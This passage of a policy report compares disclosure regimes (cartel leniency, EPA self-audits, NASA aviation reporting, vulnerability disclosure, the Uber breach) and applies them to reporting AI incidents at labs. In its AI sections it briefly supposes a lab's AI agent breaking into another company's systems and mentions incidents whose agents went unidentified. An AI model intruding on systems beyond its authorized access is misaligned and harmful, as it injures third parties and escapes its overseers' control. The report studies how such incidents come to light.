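| 60 for both firms | Confess | 60 | 110 |
| 20 for the first confessor, 60 for the other | Stay silent | 32 | 160 |
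| 20 for the first confessor, 60 for the other | Confess | 20 | 90 |

Firms may still race to confess even if they have to pay damages. With damages of 60 for both firms, Firm A does better by confessing if it thinks Firm B is more than about 36% likely to confess. Hammond describes an emergency meeting of five cartel members at which one chair is empty and the missing man has not returned calls. The others cannot tell whether he has gone to the authorities or missed his plane. They should already have confessed if they would owe no damages, but with damages of 60 they have to decide whether his absence makes a confession at least 36% likely.

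### What US law did about damages

US law makes lawsuits especially expensive for a company that confesses. Victims of a cartel can claim three times their losses, and they can collect the entire sum from any one member. In 2004 Congress passed the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, which limits what a successful leniency applicant owes to the actual damages caused by its own conduct, if it helps the victims with their case. The act also raised the maximum prison sentence from 3 years to 10 and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million.

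In the game, a cut of this size makes confessing the best choice again, but its effect in practice was hard to see. The division received 78 applications in the six fiscal years before the year of the act and 81 in the six after it. Applications had already peaked at 25 in 2003, before the act passed. More encouragingly, successful applications from companies reporting a previously unknown cartel nearly doubled, from 17 to 33, not counting companies already under investigation for something else. Officials told GAO they weren't sure whether the act had caused this. Other countries were introducing leniency programs at the same time, which made it more attractive to confess everywhere at once.

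GAO also interviewed lawyers for 18 companies that had received leniency. The lawyers generally ranked prison and corporate fines above civil damages as reasons to confess. But the sample excluded companies that stayed silent for fear of lawsuits, so damages may matter more than this ranking suggests.

The act also caused some unnecessary confessions. In fiscal year 2005, companies withdrew or the division rejected 19 of the 25 applications, in 17 cases because there had been no criminal violation. Officials thought that companies had rushed to report borderline conduct to get the protection from damages. They credited markers with later reducing the problem, because companies often discovered during the marker period that they had nothing to confess.

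### Why applications fell in Europe

Private lawsuits over cartels were much rarer in Europe for a long time. In 2014 the EU adopted a Damages Directive, which required member states to make such suits easier. Leniency applications in Europe then fell by 60% between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta. Across OECD countries, they fell from 432 in 2015 to 163 in 2020. *The European Commission pleads for leniency, but does it convince potential applicants?*, by the law firm Linklaters, links this drop to the growth in damages claims. The pandemic cannot explain most of the drop, because the average number of applications was already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015.

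The game predicts this when damages rise. The EU did try to protect companies that confess. Under the directive, they normally pay only for harm to their own customers and suppliers, and courts cannot order them to give their leniency statements to the people suing them. But a company that has confessed has little reason to appeal against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it first, and victims can sue it before they can sue the others.

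An experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, which Lapenta describes, modestly supports the explanation. Groups of three people played firms that could agree on prices and then confess. When the experimenters added private damages, participants confessed less often and the cartels became more stable, but the drop in confessions was not statistically significant.

The timing fits less well with the idea that private suits discourage leniency applications. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that receive many applications and had recently made private suits easier. Applications fell in most of them afterwards, but in some countries the decline had started earlier, and in others applications soon recovered. The United States is a bigger difficulty, because it had allowed private cartel suits for decades and introduced no comparable change, yet its applications fell about as steeply (Competition Policy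 International, 2022).

Something else must therefore have changed. Ginsburg and Cheng, in *The Decline in U.S. Criminal Antitrust Cases*, suggest that large fines in many countries have made confessing in any one of them less attractive. They also suggest that technology lets companies coordinate prices without an explicit agreement, which is often legal and leaves them nothing to confess.

Paperwork may also deter companies from applying. In a 2019–2020 survey, 17% of practitioners named the burden of applying and cooperating as the main reason for the decline. A company in an international cartel may have to apply separately in several countries, each with its own rules.

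The most optimistic explanation is that leniency worked so well that fewer cartels exist. Lapenta doubts this because studies in the EU and US suggest that a high proportion of cartels go undetected, and that this proportion has barely changed in decades. The OECD, comparing 2015–2017 with 2022–2024, notes that a decline in enforcement activity could mean either less wrongdoing or less detection.

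Leniency may also have weakened the threat that makes companies confess. Between 2010 and 2017, 23 of the European Commission's 25 cartel investigations came from leniency applications. An authority with a steady supply of confessions may move its staff away from finding cartels by other means, and companies eventually notice. In a model by the economists Harrington and Chang, a leniency program reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays as strong as before, but can increase it if handling confessions takes up staff who would have looked for other cartels.

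A reduced fear of detection could also explain the American decline. In the version of the game with the damages limit, confessing alone costs 20 and staying silent costs 32. If the detection probability falls from 20% to 10%, staying silent costs only 16, and joint silence becomes stable again even though damages have not changed. Lapenta concludes that no single cause explains the whole decline. Lawsuits probably contributed in Europe, and a reduced fear of detection probably contributed in both places.

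Researchers also disagree about whether the threat of prison encourages cartel members to confess. Hammond considers it the greatest incentive and says that some international cartels avoided the US market because their executives feared American jails. Yet Australia received fewer leniency applications in the four years after it introduced prison sentences for cartel offenses in 2009. This may be because cartel members with more to lose watch each other more closely and punish anyone who seems likely to defect.

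Some economists propose exempting the first cartel member to confess from all damages and making the other members pay the victims. This would restore the incentive to confess first, but victims would not be fully compensated if the other members could not pay in full. A similar exemption would be harder to justify for an AI lab that acted alone, because no accomplices could pay in its place.

### Environmental violations, where one company knows

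A factory that breaks pollution rules usually has no accomplices, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot rely on a race to confess first. It instead has a standing self-disclosure policy, the Audit Policy, which it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000. Environmental penalties generally have two parts, one based on how serious the violation was and one that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law. EPA cancels all of the seriousness part for a company that meets nine conditions, but can still collect the savings.

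Suppose a company saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the normal penalty would be that $200,000 plus $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the company discloses the violation, it pays only the $200,000. It ends up no better off than if it had bought the filter on time, so it gains little from breaking the rules first and confessing later.

To qualify for the full reduction, a company must meet these conditions:

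1. It finds the violation through an audit or a compliance program.
2. It finds it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already requires.
3. It tells EPA within 21 days.
4. It finds and discloses the violation independently, before the government or somebody else would have exposed it.
5. It corrects the violation quickly.
6. It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It has not committed the same violation repeatedly.
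8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, did not potentially create an imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
9. It cooperates with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first can still get a partial reduction, according to the National Law Review. *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) explains that the EPA also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution.

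About 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. That is roughly 1,100 a year, far more than any cartel program receives. Many of these disclosures are probably minor. In 2015 EPA launched an online system that automatically handles what it calls "more routine types of disclosures", and the eighth condition gives companies little reason to use the policy for a disaster. The total is therefore weak evidence of how much serious pollution the policy has brought to light.

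The eighth condition excludes violations that could have caused grave harm, even if they did not. EPA has good reasons not to forgive a company that has endangered a town. But an AI regulator that copied this condition would deny leniency for the most dangerous near misses. If its main goal were to learn about near misses, those would be the ones it most needed to hear about.

### Do companies that report themselves improve?

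A company could disclose a minor violation to look responsible and then carry on as before. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) tested whether self-reporting is a sign that a company actually polices itself. They examined how regulators treated companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing, and what happened to those companies' compliance and environmental performance.

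Regulators treated self-reporting as a good sign and moved their enforcement resources elsewhere. The lighter treatment seemed justified, because the companies that had disclosed went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Better compliance alone would be weak evidence, since inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. Toffel and Short offer stronger evidence in the 2008 version of the study, which found that accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common, on average, at facilities that had committed to police themselves.

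In the 2008 version, however, the improvement was clear among facilities with clean compliance records, but there was no evidence of it among those with poor records. A regulator would therefore be mistaken to relax its scrutiny of every company that confesses, because those with poor records most need watching. The study also cannot fully show that self-policing caused the improvement, since a company already planning to improve might be more willing to disclose.

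*Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Short's research on hundreds of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. The research suggests that companies that commit to police themselves are more likely to do so when regulators watch them, and that surveillance works better than warnings. This creates a dilemma for regulators, because they reward disclosure partly with fewer inspections, but inspections help ensure that companies keep the promises they made in return.

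### The Justice Department's wider policy

In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide self-disclosure policy for corporate crime. The policy doesn't cover antitrust, which keeps its own program. A company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly puts things right will normally avoid prosecution, a fine and an outside monitor, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self disclosure policy all criminal cases*. Prosecutors have more discretion if the misconduct was especially serious or widespread, or if the company has offended before. Companies that report but narrowly fail to qualify can still get a reduced fine, though the discount is smaller than under the old policy, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*.

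An AI company could use this policy if it feared that an incident involved a crime, such as unauthorized access to computers. The policy does not help with incidents that were dangerous or embarrassing but not criminal. It also does not protect the company from lawsuits by people its system harmed.

### When an AI incident resembles a cartel

When several parties know about a hidden AI incident, it is somewhat like a cartel. If a lab's agent breaks into another company's systems, the lab's engineers may know, an outside evaluator may have seen the logs, and the victim may notice the intrusion. The Hugging Face breach and the DseWiki incident both had identifiable victims, although the wiki's moderator could not tell whose agents were responsible.

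Whether a lab discloses can depend more on how many people know what happened than on the terms it is offered. Suppose a lab faces a fine of 100 and damages of 60, as in the game, and a regulator promises to waive the fine if the lab discloses. Disclosure then costs 60, so the lab discloses only if its chance of being caught is above 37.5%. If there is a 10% chance that an employee will talk and, independently, a 10% chance that an evaluator will, the lab has a 19% chance of being caught. Staying silent costs about 30 on average, so the lab doesn't disclose. If a victim also has a 30% chance of tracing the intrusion to the lab, the chance of being caught rises to 43%. Staying silent then costs about 69 on average, so the lab discloses.

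Unlike a cartel member, an evaluator or a victim usually has nothing to confess, so leniency gives neither of them a reason to come forward. Legislators could create something closer to the race to confess between cartel members by requiring both labs and their evaluators to report serious incidents and penalizing those that don't. Each would then risk a penalty if the other reported first. Two labs that agreed to hide an incident affecting both of them would fit the cartel model even better.

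Often only one company knows about an incident, especially a near miss during internal use. A rule that rewards only the first company to confess is useless in these cases because no other company could confess first, so an EPA-style policy is the better model. Disclosure would depend on inspections or some other way for outsiders to find out about incidents. An AI regulator that offered EPA's terms without an equivalent of EPA's inspectors would rely mostly on companies' goodwill.

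Some features of the cartel program could still help. A lab that has found something odd in its logs but doesn't yet know what happened could use a marker to notify the authority at once, then take 30 days to investigate without losing its protection. If one of a lab's incidents had already been exposed, an offer like Amnesty Plus would give the lab a reason to search for others and report them before anyone else found them.

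Even when only one company knows about an incident, its employees could race to report it before the company does, as in Hammond's example of the executive and the secretary. But that race depends on the executive's fear of prison. An engineer who helped hide an AI incident that broke no law would have no penalty to escape, so individual leniency would give them no reason to report it.

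## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

Pilots can be punished for mistakes that hurt nobody, so they have a reason to hide them. Since 1976 the United States has offered to waive penalties in return for reports, many of which describe near misses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Pilots report to an agency other than the regulator, which removes their names, whereas tax evaders and cartel members have to confess to the authority that could punish them.

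### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, which NASA (2023) identifies as United, told its own pilots about the incident, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

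The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, set up a reporting program in the spring of 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licenses would discourage people from trusting the program. It therefore agreed to pay NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect and analyze the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System on April 15, 1976.

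### What happens to a report

Suppose a copilot enters the wrong altitude and the plane descends 400 feet too low before she notices. Nobody is hurt, and the controller may not have seen it. She describes the event on a NASA form, online or on paper. The form's identification strip holds her name and contact details.

NASA's analysts first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on the report.

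The copilot's report describes neither an accident nor a crime. An analyst can use the identification strip to contact her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analyst also deletes everything else that could identify her or other people in the report. The FAA circular that sets out the rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

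If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert, with names removed, to the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA issued 36 such alerts in February 2026. It also puts selected reports in a public database and publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, so that crews at other airlines can learn from them.

### What the FAA waives

The FAA may not use the copilot's report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. It can still find out about her mistake in some other way, for example from radar, and record a violation. If it does, she can produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will not fine her or suspend her license as long as she meets four conditions:

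- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she is unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver removes the penalty but leaves the violation on record, and that violation disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for five years. Reports have no such limit, so a cautious pilot can file one after every mistake. The first condition requires the violation to be inadvertent, which is stricter than requiring that it not be deliberate. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot did not qualify.

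These terms make it much easier to persuade a pilot to confess than a tax evader, who had to pay a large penalty. The copilot pays nothing and doesn't reveal her name to the FAA. If a suspension would cost her $15,000 and the FAA has a 2% chance of noticing the mistake, filing the form saves her $300 on average, so even a small chance of detection makes it worth half an hour of her time.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days and 106,087 in 2023, according to a NASA briefing. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. It has received more than 2.3 million in total.

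### Programs inside the airlines

NASA can warn the industry, but it cannot retrain a copilot or rewrite an airline's checklist. Airlines make such changes through Aviation Safety Action Programs, the first of which American Airlines started in 1994. Employees report to their own company, and a committee with one member each from management, the employees' union and the FAA reviews the reports.

The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what to do about it. Consensus requires only that each member find the decision acceptable. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides. The committee can interview the employee and require training or counseling, and FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) says the FAA takes no action over accepted reports. An employee who fails to complete the training loses this protection. Pilots who fly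 together also face a mild version of the cartel member's problem. If the copilot reports a mistake and the captain does not, the committee may invite the captain to report it too. A captain who refuses faces an ordinary FAA investigation.

A separate policy lets airlines disclose their own safety violations, such as a missed inspection, without paying a fine. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) requires the airline to tell the FAA immediately, normally within 24 hours of discovering the violation and before the FAA learns of it. The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate. The airline must also stop the violation at once and agree on what the FAA calls a comprehensive fix, including a later audit to check that it worked.

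An airline can still use this policy if the FAA first learned of the violation from an employee's report to the airline's own program. Without that exception, any employee's report could make the airline lose its immunity, and managers would have a reason to discourage reporting.

### Southwest Airlines and its inspector

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s regularly for cracks. On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these checks on 46 aircraft. The next day, it told the FAA inspector who oversaw its maintenance.

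The rules required Southwest to ground the planes and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead, the inspector encouraged the airline to use the disclosure program and accepted its formal disclosure on March 19. Southwest stated that it was now complying, which should have meant that it had inspected or grounded all 46 planes. But it kept flying them for eight days after first telling the FAA, on 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. When it checked the planes, it found cracks in five.

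These figures come from the *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The review found that the same inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without a manager's review. Southwest's contact for the FAA had worked for that inspector, and had moved from the agency to the airline in two weeks. The FAA had also accepted earlier disclosures of similar violations without making sure Southwest had fixed the cause. Southwest violated four safety orders a total of eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008.

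Enforcing the program's written conditions would have prevented most of this, since they required the airline to stop the violation immediately. But the only person checking them was willing to overlook them, so the airline could disclose the violation and keep flying the planes. Two other FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement. After one of them complained, someone made an anonymous accusation against him. The FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated, but never substantiated the accusation. The inspector who had let the planes fly merely moved to another FAA office.

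The FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million and agreed that a second official would review disclosures, but it refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors regularly between airlines. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, announced that the FAA had for a second time knowingly let Southwest disclose a violation and keep flying unsafe planes. A later FAA investigation found that the same local office had wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure program, including two accidents in 2019.

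### Pilots who stopped reporting

Some pilots left airline reporting programs that they thought were too strict. Delta's pilots left theirs in December 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways followed in late 2008. All four groups said they supported the idea of such programs, but they disagreed with their employers about what an airline could do to a pilot who had admitted a mistake.

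According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), many pilots saw extra flying tests and simulator training as punishments. Delta's managers said the union objected even to interviews with pilots who had filed reports. At American, the airline wanted to keep its right to discipline pilots over events it had also discovered by other means, while the union wanted to limit that right.

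Each side had a reasonable argument. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may need more training, whatever they were promised. But if colleagues see the training as a penalty, some of them will not report their next mistake. The FAA's guidance did little to settle the disagreement. In its 2005 survey of committee members, half said people saw the scheme as an "amnesty program", though that share fell to a quarter by 2007.

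These disputes were more damaging because of a rule left over from the programs' experimental period, under which each program expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) quotes an American Airlines manager who thought the problems would probably not have come up without this rule. A pilots' union official wanted to keep some form of renewal because the programs depend on trust, which new people have to rebuild. Delta's program returned in January 2009. The FAA now lets programs continue indefinitely and reviews them every two years.

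Courts also threatened the confidentiality of reports. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006 and 49 people died, a federal judge upheld an order to release reports from Comair's program. He ruled that Congress could have made such reports confidential but had not. An airline's promise of confidentiality therefore didn't bind a court, much as a competition authority's promise of leniency doesn't bind a cartel's customers. The foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. They were campaigning for legal protection, and the figure is hard to check, but GAO found that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment had deterred full participation, especially by smaller airlines.

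### Reports that nobody acted on

Even a trusted program achieves little if nobody uses the reports. In 2009 the inspector general found that airlines kept the reports on their own computers and sent the FAA only quarterly summaries. One airline's summary listed three safety improvements from 310 reports and did not describe what the other reports were about. The FAA could not look for problems that several airlines shared, although a lack of shared information had led to the NASA system.

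On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB found that warnings of such a collision had been accumulating for years. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gave Congress figures from several sources, which the table converts to yearly averages.

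| Source | Period | What it recorded | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programs | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | 18 |
| Radar-based flight tracks | 2018 to 2025 | Helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of airplanes using the airport | 67 |
| Collision-avoidance systems in cockpits | April 2023 to March 2025 | Instructions to a crew to maneuver, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 180 |
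| FAA system that flags risky traffic | October 2021 to December 2024 | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 4,680 |

In many of the encounters counted in the last figure, a pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it, and so may have thought there was nothing to report. Others happened without the pilots noticing. The figure therefore doesn't mean that pilots hid thousands of near misses. But even the 18 reports a year described several of the problems that later contributed to the crash, including helicopters flying too high and one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes.

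After a near miss in 2013 in almost the same place, a working group of controllers at the airport's tower proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's automated system produced 874 preliminary reports about the area. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision.

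In the Army, removing the fear of punishment was not enough to get pilots to report hazards. Army pilots told investigators that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet those in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. They gave no reason, but studies of other pilots suggest that many don't report because it takes effort or because they doubt that anything will change.

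Many helicopter operators never learned that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the crash to several failures, including the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations. The NTSB wants the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one.

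### Did the reports make flying safer?

Airline flying in the United States is much safer than it was in 1974, and supporters of confidential reporting give it part of the credit. Their best evidence is the changes that the reports contributed to. NASA lists the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, along with training that teaches crews to work as a team and the development of collision-avoidance systems. NASA has also issued more than 8,150 alerts. These examples show that people who could fix hazards read the reports and sometimes acted on them.

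It is much harder to show how many accidents this prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable. The system covered the whole country from the start, so there are no similar American airlines without it for comparison. Other safety improvements came over the same period. In the mid-1970s the FAA began to require airliners to carry alarms that warn crews when they are too close to the ground, the danger that killed the people on Flight 514. Later, airlines began to analyze recorded flight data, and accident investigations led to new inspections, like the ones Southwest missed, that found cracks no pilot could have reported from the cockpit.

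The number of reports alone doesn't show whether flying is getting safer, because it depends on how often people report as well as on how often things go wrong. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude mistakes in a year and report 10% of them, producing 100 reports. The next year they make only 800 mistakes, but a publicity campraign raises the reporting rate to 20%, producing 160 reports. Reports have risen by 60% even though mistakes have fallen by 20%. The FAA faced this problem with its own controllers. Recorded controller errors rose between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, but it was unclear whether controllers were making more mistakes or the agency was getting better at recording them, according to FAA's *Management Challenge*.

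The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the drop in flights during the pandemic. Immunity also distorts the sample, since pilots have the most reason to file when they think the FAA may have noticed a violation. On a page about the data, the FAA acknowledges this motive but says it is becoming less common. The FAA also warns there that even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

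Pilots' reports are more useful for explaining events than for counting them. Radar can show that a helicopter passed 400 feet below a jet, but only the people involved can say that they misheard an instruction or were too busy to look outside. Confidential reporting has probably made flying safer, though nobody can say by how much, and the best evidence for it is the specific hazards it has helped people understand and fix.

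### What an AI version would need

NASA's independence from the regulator would be easy to copy. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* proposed a trusted third party for much the same reason. The waiver would be harder to copy, because an engineer at an AI lab has no license that a regulator could suspend. Engineers are more likely to fear their employer, so they would probably care less about immunity from the government than about an agreement like those in the airline programs, which limit what the company can do to people who report.

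Removing names from reports would protect people who report AI incidents less than it protects flight crews. Thousands of crews fly similar planes on similar routes, so a report about a wrong altitude could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so an account of strange behavior by an unreleased model could point to a single lab, or even a single team. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry scheme from 2026, faces the same problem.

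Labs have an advantage over the airlines of 1976 because they can keep detailed logs of what their models do. OpenAI did not notice some of its incidents until months later, so its employees could not have reported them at the time. Software that searched the logs for such incidents could do for a lab what radar did around Washington, and staff reports could then explain how the incidents happened. But the FAA had both kinds of information before the 2025 collision, so someone at the lab or the regulator would also need the authority and the duty to act on it.

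## Legal protection for outsiders who report flaws

Unlike pilots and cartel members, who report their own conduct, security researchers report weaknesses in other people's systems, often before the owner knows about them. They can therefore help where leniency can't, since a company can't confess to a flaw it hasn't noticed. But researchers may break the law simply by looking for a flaw, so they mainly need permission to look, rather than forgiveness afterward.

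### Why researchers feared prosecution

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It makes most intentional, unauthorized access to a computer a crime, and anyone who suffers significant loss from such access can sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). To confirm a suspicion that a website shows customers one another's records, a researcher may have to open a record she has no permission to see.

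Prosecutors also used the act broadly. In 2011 the Justice Department charged the activist Aaron Swartz under it for downloading large numbers of academic articles in violation of computer-use policies. He died by suicide in 2013, before trial.

A researcher with no stake in the system gains little by taking this risk. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the owner will sue her, and defending herself would cost $50,000 (both figures are invented), reporting the flaw costs her $500 on average. The copilot in the aviation example, by contrast, saved $300 by filing a report.

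The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US government networks, gives two other reasons people don't report flaws to federal agencies. Some can't find out where to send a report. Others get no useful reply, conclude that the agency won't fix the flaw, and publish it to force a repair, which also alerts criminals.

### What a vulnerability disclosure program promises

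A vulnerability disclosure program is an organization's published terms on which outsiders may look for and report security flaws. In September 2020, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* gave civilian federal agencies 180 days to publish such terms. Each agency had to state:

- which systems outsiders may test, and by what methods
- where to send a report, which can be anonymous
- that it will not pursue or recommend legal action over research that it concludes was a good-faith attempt to follow the policy, and will treat that research as authorized
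- when the reporter can expect a reply

The agency can ask a reporter to keep the flaw quiet for a reasonable, limited time while it makes repairs. It can't otherwise restrict what the reporter tells others, and it can't limit testing to US citizens or to researchers it has vetted. Agencies could start with a single system but had to cover all their internet-accessible systems within two years.

The directive doesn't require agencies to run a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports. Payment attracts more people, but CISA warns that it can also attract more poor reports.

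By the end of 2022, people had sent 4,091 reports through a platform that CISA opened in 2021, according to SC Media. Agencies judged 1,330 of them valid, including 192 reports of critical flaws, and had fixed about 85% of the valid ones in an average of 38 days. In 2023, the platform served 51 agencies and received 7,058 reports, according to The Record. Of these, 1,094 were valid, and they led to 872 repairs.

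Fewer than one in six of the 2023 reports were valid, so agencies had to sort through many invalid ones. The figures also don't show how many researchers would have reported without the legal promise, or how many of the flaws an agency's own staff would have found. But outsiders did find serious flaws that had not yet been fixed, and agencies repaired most of them.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

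An agency's promise not to sue protects a researcher less if a prosecutor can still bring charges. In 2022 the Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the findings mainly to make that type of system or its users safer.

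Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, whatever they call their work. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough by itself for a federal charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the act. If the specialists advise against charges, prosecutors must inform the deputy attorney general and sometimes need the deputy's approval.

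Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy "a good start" in a statement to SC Media, but objected that it protects only research done "solely" in good faith. That word could cause trouble for researchers who also hope to earn a bounty or build a reputation. The policy's effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the prosecutions it may have prevented.

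The policy also left the act unchanged. Crowell & Moring points out that the policy created no new rights and doesn't affect civil lawsuits, so a company can still sue a researcher whom the department would not charge. It doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors either. An agency's disclosure policy covers less, because it binds only that agency. If a researcher's test reaches a private contractor's servers, the contractor hasn't promised anything. A researcher in Berlin who tests a system in Washington may need permission under two countries' laws and from more than one owner.

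### How Uber used a bug bounty to hide a breach

In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's data storage in publicly visible code on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share code. The hacker used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began to investigate how Uber protected its data.

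Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crimes, as its chief security officer in 2015. He gave the FTC a presentation on Uber's security and testified about encryption and other subjects. In the fall of 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and downloaded the names and license numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

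Uber already had a bug bounty program. In the program's first 100 days, Uber received more than 2,000 reports, fixed over 160 flaws and paid out more than $345,000, or roughly $2,000 per flaw fixed. Sullivan and his colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 through the program. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the break-in as research and didn't mention that they had downloaded anything. They first signed under pseudonyms, then again under their real names once Uber had identified them and tracked them down.

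Nobody told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan approved new statements telling the FTC that the stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the incident but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then withdrew its settlement with Uber and drew up another with more reporting duties.

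One of the hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. He received three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in its June 29 *Order List* (2026).

Sullivan's lawyers describe the same events as a bug bounty working as intended. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello say that the program's rules already required confidentiality, that the chief executive at the time approved the payment, and that the stolen data never spread. They also quote the sentencing judge, who called the payment and the agreement "part of the ability to solve the problem" and did not consider them a cover-up.

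The judge may well have been right about the payment, since getting the data deleted protected the drivers and customers. The false statements are much harder to defend, because Uber could have had the data deleted and also told the FTC.

Sullivan also argued that there was no felony for him to conceal, because Uber had authorized the hackers' access afterwards by signing the agreement. Courthouse News reports that one judge asked at the hearing when a payment stops being a bug bounty and becomes "unauthorized hush money". The Ninth Circuit ruled that authorization depends on what the owner had allowed at the time of access. Otherwise, it reasoned, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on immunity as part of the deal. And if companies could grant permission retroactively, they could also withdraw it retroactively, which would make criminals of honest researchers who had permission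 when they acted.

That reasoning protects researchers from a company that later changes its mind. However, the court did not decide whether a bug bounty program can authorize access to protected computers even in advance, and such programs depend legally on that authorization.

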